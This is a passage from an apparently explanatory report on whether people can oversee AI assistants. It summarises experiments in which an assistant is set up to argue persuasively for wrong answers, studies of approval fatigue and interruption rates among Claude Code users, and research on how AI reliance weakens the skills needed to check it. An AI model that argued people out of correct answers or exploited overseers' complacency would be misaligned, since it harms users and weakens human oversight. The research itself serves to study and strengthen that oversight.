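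In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In some versions participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they got no feedback. In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its side.

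| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Fifth piece of advice | Switched, after a record of all right | Half right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the person was unsure about | Right about half the time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One the person was unsure about | Right about half the time | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the person was sure about, and right | Always wrong | 67% | – | 21% |
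| 3 | No | One the person was sure about, and right | Always wrong | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | One the person was sure about | Right about half the time | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people were about three times as likely to follow an assistant that had always been right as one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, slightly more people followed the one that had always been wrong, but each group had only about 50 people, so that difference could easily be chance. People without feedback still rated the assistant that had always been wrong as less persuasive and more deceptive, but there is no sign that this made them follow it less. The margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Experiment 2 found a similar result, with almost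 identical figures for all three track records.

Other participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. Far fewer of them switched, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to learn how good a source is in much the same way whether or not it gives arguments, and the arguments make them more likely to follow it.

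### What the feedback taught

In Experiment 3, the assistant's last piece of advice was always wrong. Of the people who had learned from feedback to trust the assistant, 67% gave up a right answer to follow that advice, compared with 38% of people who had the same assistant but no feedback. Feedback taught people how far to trust the assistant, and this made them more likely to follow its one mistake.

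They weren't being foolish. By then, feedback had shown them that the assistant had been right four times out of four and that two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, says that a source with *k* right answers out of *n* will be right next time with probability

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This gives 5/6 for the assistant and 1/2 for the person. If their mistakes are independent, the assistant is right in 83% of their disagreements. After four wrong answers, it would be right in only 17%. Switching therefore improved the odds of being right in one group and reduced them in the other, and most people in each group chose accordingly.

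If an assistant is right 95% of the time, its first four answers will all be right for 81% of users (0.95^4). Perfect feedback on those answers would teach these users to trust the assistant. That trust is correct on average, but it would make them more likely to accept the 5% of answers that are wrong. Feedback can therefore make users' overall reliance on an assistant better calibrated without making them better at detecting its errors.

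Feedback also had less effect on people who knew little about the question. In Experiment 1, people who had just watched the assistant get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still switched to its answer on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance.

In Experiment 4, adults recruited online got advice from either a newer model, GPT-5, or another participant. Both advisers had the same instructions to persuade them. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI models starts high and that people mostly lose it when they see errors. But trust can also grow. When the AI had a perfect record,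 switching rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, in an analysis that made the two conversations more comparable.

### Noticing errors but still following the assistant

People had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback switched to the assistant's side 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But in the fifth conversation, people whose assistant had always argued for wrong answers were about as likely to follow it as people whose assistant had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the first group had felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, users can notice an assistant's error and still not learn to trust it less.

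People were better at resisting falsehoods when they were more confident. Jones and colleagues combined data from all four experiments and estimated that people who were right gave in 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are least confident when they most need this protection. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people had rated at least 90% certain were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the assistant's arguments, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat better.

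Participants also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. After it had misled them in every conversation, and feedback had shown this, they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as someone having told it to mislead them. The difference matters for oversight because an honest mistake may call for correction, whereas people should stop using a deceptive system and report it.

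Most participants in the experiments were undergraduates, nobody earned money for being right, and five short conversations in one session can't show what hundreds of conversations over months would do. The design also removed a cue that people might use in daily life, which is whether an adviser confidently agrees with them. Earlier research found that people could judge human advisers without feedback partly by using this cue, which works for people who are usually right. In these experiments, participants had been wrong on exactly half of the first four questions and the assistant agreed with them on exactly half, so they couldn't use agreement to judge its accuracy. Ordinary users who know their subject might do better than the groups without feedback did.

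### How soon and how clearly an error shows

In daily life, people get partial feedback on whether a chatbot was right. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear. A rejected job application has many possible causes besides bad advice from a chatbot. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

Four everyday requests show that delay and ambiguity are separate problems. The percentages in this table are invented, with the assistant's error rate set at 5% for each kind of request.

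| Request | When an error would show | Chance of a visibly bad result if the answer is wrong | Chance if the answer is right | Chance that the answer was wrong, given a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Seconds | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| A recipe | An hour or two | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| A remedy for a minor illness | Days or weeks | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| A fact about a politician's record | Perhaps never | 0% | 0% | – |

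The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the recipe, 3% of all requests (5% × 60%) produce a bad dish because the recipe was wrong, and 9.5% (95% × 10%) produce one for some other reason, such as a hot oven. Wrong recipes therefore account for 24% of the bad dishes (3 / 12.5).

When code crashes, the programmer has good reason to suspect the assistant. When a cough lingers, the illness is usually to blame rather than the assistant's advice, so even an attentive user would learn little from it. Users learn just as little from getting better, because on these figures 80% of people who receive a wrong remedy recover anyway, and they may credit the assistant. A false claim about a politician has no visible effect, so a user who repeats it may never find out that it was wrong.

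Within each kind of request, some answers are also harder to check than others. Code can run as expected and still expose customers' passwords. A recipe for preserving vegetables can taste good and cause food poisoning. But a pharmacist can say in a minute whether two medicines are safe together, and an official record may show how a politician voted. People can often find out whether an answer is right if they look, but they have to suspect an error first or check out of habit.

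A person could therefore learn to judge an assistant's code well but still judge its medical answers poorly. There is also a risk that people will extend trust earned on tasks with quick feedback to tasks without it. Jones and colleagues didn't test this, because all their questions were of the same general kind.

### What experienced users do differently

Companies that run chatbots can observe real tasks over long periods, which researchers can't do in laboratory experiments. But the companies usually don't know whether the chatbot's answers were right, so they measure users' behavior rather than how often users catch errors.

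For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), the company used its own model, Claude, to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It looked for 11 behaviours that it considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning. About an eighth of the conversations produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. In these, users gave more direction but questioned less:

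| Behaviour | Difference when Claude made a product (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

One explanation is that people assume polished work is finished. But Anthropic also notes that accuracy may matter less in tasks like designing a web page, and that users may check the work in ways the company can't see, such as running the code or showing the document to a colleague. Running code is a much better check than asking Claude to explain it, so some of the users who seemed to question Claude's work least may have checked it more effectively than the others.

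The index also found that users who refined Claude's first answer were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't. Anthropic therefore recommends continuing the conversation. But users have more chances to show any behaviour in a longer conversation, so the figure doesn't show that refining answers makes people more critical. The index doesn't compare new users with experienced ones, which Anthropic listed as future work.

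*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compares longer-standing and newer users in a sample of a million conversations from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. Longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less often.

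Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios in *America's next class war* (2026) that the analysis "shows you can develop skills" for getting more value from a chatbot. The report itself is more cautious, noting that early adopters may have been more capable from the start and that people who got poor results may have left before they could be counted. Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded, so it might well have recorded a success when it gave a false answer and the user thanked it. The measure is suited to testing whether people learn to get what they ask for, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they learn to notice when an answer is wrong.

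### Approving and interrupting an agent

Experience changes how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, covers a period when Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. That share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

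Anthropic interprets this as better-targeted supervision. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one and have little need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Other data from Claude Code partly support this interpretation. In an August 2026 article, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan covers many actions, so it makes sense to examine plans more closely, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake.

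The other interpretation is that users are growing complacent. Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex, and a quarter of sessions began with the permission requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of complacency, since nearly all the actions were probably safe. The paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, which is stronger evidence because those commands should have been refused.

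The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems, because interruptions can go up while total objections go down. Suppose a turn contains ten actions and a user refuses 3% of actions. If the refusals are independent of each other, that user refuses at least one action in about 26% of turns (1 − 0.97^10), not counting any interruptions. An experienced user who approves every action automatically and interrupts 9% of turns objects in only those 9%.

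Choosing between the two interpretations requires knowing which turns were going wrong. If 20 of 1,000 turns were going seriously wrong, an experienced user who interrupted 90 of the 1,000 might have caught 18 of those 20 or only two. Anthropic's published figures fit either case. They also don't separate the effect of practice from differences between people who use Claude Code 750 times and people who give up after ten.

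Intervening less can also be the right response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But since August 2026, an automated check has replaced permission requests by default in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Many newcomers outside the company therefore no longer start by approving each action themselves, and they get less early practice in overseeing the agent.

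### Knowing about AI and judging it well

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports a pair of experiments which found that people who knew more about AI judged their own work with it less accurately. In one, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once on each. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study. On average, the ChatGPT users got about 13 problems right but thought they had got 17.

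People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. In a second experiment, with 452 people, participants still overestimated their scores when offered a bonus for estimating them correctly. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, adds that participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and that most of them pasted in the question and accepted the reply. ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people using it.

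Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy "might be very technical" and doesn't help people interact with these systems well. Someone can know how a language model learns from text without knowing whether it has misread a particular logic problem. But some of the link between literacy and overconfidence may come from how literacy was measured. People rated their own understanding and skills in a questionnaire, and those who rate themselves highly on one thing may do so on another. The questionnaire also doesn't measure how long someone has used chatbots, so the result is only indirect evidence about experience.

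Skill at using a chatbot may matter more than knowledge about AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly in engineering, to study how language models work with either free ChatGPT or any resources except chatbots. The students studied for at least three hours a day for three days, then took an exam. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%. Uneven dropout may have biased the comparison, because 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and only nine left the group with it.

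The students who gained most from ChatGPT were those more skilled at writing prompts, filtering and verifying the answers, and refining both, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge didn't gain significantly more than others. Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had this competence.

More time with ChatGPT didn't help beginners score higher. Anand and Idan told some beginners to study for four hours a day instead of three, and they scored 37%, compared with 38% for beginners on the ordinary schedule. Beginners who got an outline of the topics and the order to study them in scored 45%, though the improvement was of borderline significance. Three extra hours in total are too few to show what a year of use would teach, but the result fits the finding that repeated conversations without feedback didn't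 teach people which assistant to follow.

This experiment is evidence that equal access can produce unequal benefits, but it is much weaker evidence about oversight. The exam tested knowledge of language models, not the ability to find a mistake in an answer, and the experiment did not randomly assign interaction skill. The paper also describes its measure of that skill inconsistently, in one place as the students' own assessment and in another as inferred from their behaviour. Students who preferred to study with chatbots tended to have more of the skill, but the correlation was weak (0.26).

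### Does distrust lead to checking?

Even if most people in a country tell pollsters that they distrust AI, they may not be well protected against its mistakes, because distrust can mean many things. Somebody may fear for their job, dislike the companies or worry about their children, and still copy a chatbot's answer about a tax deadline. Even people who doubt an assistant's accuracy may still follow it. In Experiment 1, people followed an assistant they had rated unreliable, and Skitka's students obeyed wrong instructions from an aid whose reliability they underestimated.

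People's accounts of their own checking are not very reliable either. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reports that some participants who said they fully verified a chatbot's output still accepted its summaries uncritically. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students rated their own AI skills and their ability to monitor their own thinking. Neither rating predicted how well they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task or how well they did on the task.

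People even misjudge whether they will use AI at all. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), one group said they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, while people who did the tasks used it on 47%. On several tasks, an average of 2.3% expected to use it, but between 21% and 54% did. Someone who doesn't expect to ask a chatbot has no reason to plan how to check its answer. To learn whether distrust protects people, pollsters would have to give the same respondents some answers with planted errors and record which ones they check.

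## Does relying on an assistant weaken the skills needed to check it?

People who decide to check an assistant's answer must also know the subject well enough to spot a mistake. If they learned it by doing work that the assistant now does, regular use could leave them less able to check its answers, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Several studies of students, programmers and doctors have found that after using an assistant, people did worse without one. Others found no loss or even a gain. The effect seems to depend largely on whether people ask the assistant to explain the work or to do it for them.

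### Why checking takes knowledge

Users who know more about a task get better results from Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's apparent knowledge of the task, from novice to expert. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above.

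The difference was larger in sessions where something went wrong, such as a failed test. Experts still reached verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than knowing how to program. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow and catches the case it gets wrong. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so people may not need deep expertise.

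This is a correlation, and it partly reflects how Claude rated users' expertise. Claude based the ratings partly on what users asked it to verify and on whether they corrected it or it corrected them, so users who caught mistakes tended to be rated higher for doing so. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, but experts may have differed from novices in other ways, such as patience.

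In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise a learner needs to tell good AI output from bad. They argue that this burden falls hardest on weaker students, who have the least knowledge to check with. They cite an experiment that gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser. Successful owners did better with it and struggling owners did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

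Dang and Nguyen then looked at a British economics course where a tutor corrected AI-generated study materials before students saw them. About three-quarters of the average gain in exam marks came from the weakest fifth of results. That fits their argument, but no group received unchecked AI materials, so extra materials of any kind might have helped these students as much.

### Three reasons for a low score without AI

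People can do badly without an assistant because they never learned the skill, learned it and lost it, or are temporarily worse just after losing access to the assistant. The invented scores below show how to tell these apart.

| | Before using AI | Just after losing access | A month later | Similar person who never used AI, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the skill | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
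| Lost the skill | 70 | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| Temporarily worse | 70 | 55 | 70 | 70 |

Researchers who test people just after they lose access to an assistant can't tell whether they have lost a skill or their performance has dropped temporarily. Testing a month later can separate the two, but researchers also need a score from before people used the assistant to know whether they ever had the skill. "Deskilling" is the right word only for losing a skill someone once had, although people often use it for temporary drops and skills never learned too.

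*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that company usage data mostly show skilled workers using abilities they already have, while experiments mostly study students and other beginners. One person can be both skilled and a beginner, such as an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar tool. Anthropic's data on coding sessions can show that expertise is associated with success, but not whether using Claude Code builds or erodes that expertise.

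### Learning something new

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version the researchers had set up as a tutor, and a third with only traditional resources such as textbooks. The tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

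During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The tutor's hints therefore prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice scores didn't produce a measurable gain on the exam.

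Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that Bastani and colleagues measured this loss within a single 90-minute session. The students may have failed to learn the material, or they may have been unsettled by suddenly having to work alone.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to do two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. The developers had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, working out what code does, and understanding the library's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code written by AI.

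Developers who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Those who used the assistant weren't significantly faster at the tasks either. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, probably because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the low scores reflect what the developers didn't learn rather than what they forgot.

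Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that access to AI raised students' scores on a later test taken without it. They randomly assigned 211 American undergraduates to work either with access to ChatGPT and any other AI tool or without AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On the test straight afterwards, the group without access averaged 56.3%, and the group with access averaged 7.2 percentage points more, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

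A week later, students who had been allowed AI still scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations), and graders gave better marks to new essays that these students wrote without it. The delayed test makes a purely temporary effect unlikely. But the first test had only five questions, so the 7.2-point gain on it was about a third of a question. A July 2026 version of the paper by Contractor and Reyes also reports more rule-breaking on that test among students with AI access, though this could explain only a modest share of the gain.

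Differences in design may explain why the two experiments disagree. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand the work to AI. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay, so the students had a reason to learn. Their two groups also spent the same amount of time on average, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In everyday life, people can spend the time AI saves them on something else.

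Relying on AI seems to have weakened the skills of many Chinese students. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county for up to 30 months. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher, and the average time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores on monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. After about two years, they scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university entrance exam.

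The students chose for themselves whether to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared how scores changed after students started using it with how they changed over the same months among students who never did. This comparison is valid only if both groups' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. A student who was losing interest in school might have turned to a chatbot for that reason, and we would then wrongly attribute to the chatbot a decline that would have happened anyway. The students also reported their own starting dates, though teachers had told them to look up their registration dates.

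The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because a drop of 1.4 standard deviations in monthly exam scores is very large. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores, which makes the drop larger in standard deviations, and that the effect is about half as big within each subject. Even the smaller effect is more than twice the size of the gain that Contractor and Reyes found. The loss from five months of use also shrank, from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

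### Just after the assistant disappears

Even about ten minutes of AI help can make people do worse immediately afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked with GPT-5, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, any of which they could skip without penalty.

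| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the group with AI who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying GPT-5's answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI (including people who failed an attention check) and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before anyone got AI help. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

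Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation. People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the results are best read as a temporary drop, partly in motivation. Participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and the researchers didn't test them again hours or days later.

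Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer and used a task closer to checking AI (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*). In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged it again. Afterward, they judged new items without the chatbot.

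Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items immediately after the conversation was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The entire decline was on fake news items, and people judged real ones about as well as before.

People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, is a better test of lasting skill. By this measure, they were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). People apparently got worse mostly within sessions and partly recovered between them. The study had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness could explain much of the decline. Still, there is no sign that three rounds of being corrected made anyone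 better at spotting fake news. The experiment also gave people almost no practice at doubting the chatbot, because Rani and colleagues had first removed the items it got wrong.

### Skills people already had

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at several centres that had started using AI to help find adenomas. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

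Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News. If AI caused the drop, the doctors lost something they already had, though that could have been the habit of looking carefully rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma.

The study was not randomized, so something else may have changed when AI arrived, such as which patients had the examination. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. This drop makes such a change more plausible. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI didn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

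Other research suggests that skills can fade without practice but don't always. Trattner cites work on pilots whose rarely practised flying skills got worse, especially mental ones such as navigation. Trattner also describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI advice helped them while they had it, and the researchers detected no loss of skill once it was gone, but no learning either.

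Some workers' skills even improve when they use AI. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence of learning among customer-support agents who used it, and an experiment in which less educated adults kept some of their gains on a later task without it. They also cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) of patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. After using it, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers didn't. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good in the assistant's drafts, much as the successful Kenyan owners knew which advice to take.

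### Tutor or substitute

In several studies, people who had asked AI for explanations did better once it was taken away than people who had asked for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant.

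Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of developers using their assistant and saw a similar split. Four developers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The four who repeatedly asked the assistant to find the bugs had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest. Two others had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. They averaged 86%, but two people are too few to prove anything.

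Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Of the students who used AI, they classified 61% as tutor-style users, 27% as mixed and 9% as having AI do the work. If about half of the 211 students had access, that last group contained only about seven people. An earlier version of the paper put 32% of users in it, so the result depends a good deal on how the researchers classify users.

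Among the Chinese students, about 81% of AI users finished homework faster than the fastest students without AI, and their homework scores matched what the AI could achieve. These students accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

In all four studies people chose how to use the assistant, and those who choose to learn may be more able or more motivated to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' data, people who had access to GPT-5 but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. Both groups worked alone, so the assistant can't explain the 12-point difference. Those who ignored it were probably more capable or more determined, even though their scores on the short test beforehand were not significantly different. Some of the gap between hint-seekers and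 answer-seekers may have the same cause.

Random assignment gives better evidence that how AI helps matters. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to get either hints or an ordinary chatbot, and only the ordinary chatbot did harm. Purpose-built tutors can also improve learning. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports on an experiment in which fewer than 200 students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help.

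People using an ordinary chatbot can choose between explanations and answers. Most of the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment and most of the Chinese students chose answers, while most of Contractor and Reyes's students, who had a test coming and money at stake, chose explanations. Someone using a chatbot to get through a lot of work is more like the developers, whom the researchers had told to hurry.

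### From weaker skills to weaker checking

Only some of the skills in these studies resemble checking an assistant.

| Study | Randomized | What a low score could mean | Skill tested without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Never learned, or temporarily worse | Solving mathematics problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | Never learned | Understanding code and finding errors in it |
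| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | Never learned (but scores rose) | Knowing and explaining a topic |
| Strömberg and colleagues | No | Never learned | School subjects |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Temporarily worse | Fractions and reading |
| Rani and colleagues | No | Temporarily worse, perhaps a lost skill | Spotting fake news |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | Lost skill | Spotting adenomas |

The developers, the news readers and the doctors all had to notice that something was wrong, which is central to oversight. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest to testing oversight of an assistant, since anyone reviewing an assistant's code has to find errors in it. But no study in the table gave people a new batch of an assistant's answers after weeks of use and counted how many errors they caught. The link between weaker skills and weaker checking is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

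One objection is that people can often check work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who has forgotten how to add fractions can check a sum with a calculator, and a manager can test whether an app works without reading its code. Losing some skills may therefore do little harm. Shen and Tamkin similarly argue that remembering a command's exact syntax will probably matter less as AI writes more code, while reading code and finding errors in it will still matter.

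But a person needs some knowledge to decide what to test. The manager who clicks through an app won't discover that it stores passwords insecurely unless somebody thinks to look. Weaker skills also make checking less worthwhile. The 3-minute check in the earlier example saved time if more than 10% of answers were wrong. If the share of errors a person finds fell by a quarter, as the developers' quiz scores did, that threshold would rise to about 13%. People who then check less also get less of the practice that might restore the skill.

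The effect on oversight could also take years to appear. Most of today's experts learned their subjects before AI could do the work, so they may keep catching errors even if they now rely on it heavily. The accountant in Anthropic's example knows which case a script will get wrong, perhaps from years of doing the accounts by hand. A trainee whose assistant has always done the accounts might never learn that such a case exists.

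## What kinds of training make people better at checking AI?

Researchers have tried to make people better at checking AI by explaining how it works, warning them about errors, redesigning the interface, having them practise spotting deliberate mistakes and teaching them to judge sources. Short explanations and warnings often make people reject more advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Practice with feedback looks more promising, although people may improve only on the kind of error they practised on.

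### Explaining how AI works

Doctors trained to evaluate AI answers critically can still follow a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

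About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who got the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors affected only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

The course wasn't enough to protect physicians in this trial, but it may have helped. Every participant had taken it, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

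To find out what instruction adds, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to two groups. One group read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other group read only a general introduction. Both groups then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematics puzzles, four of which were wrong.

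| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected right advice | 37% | 19% |

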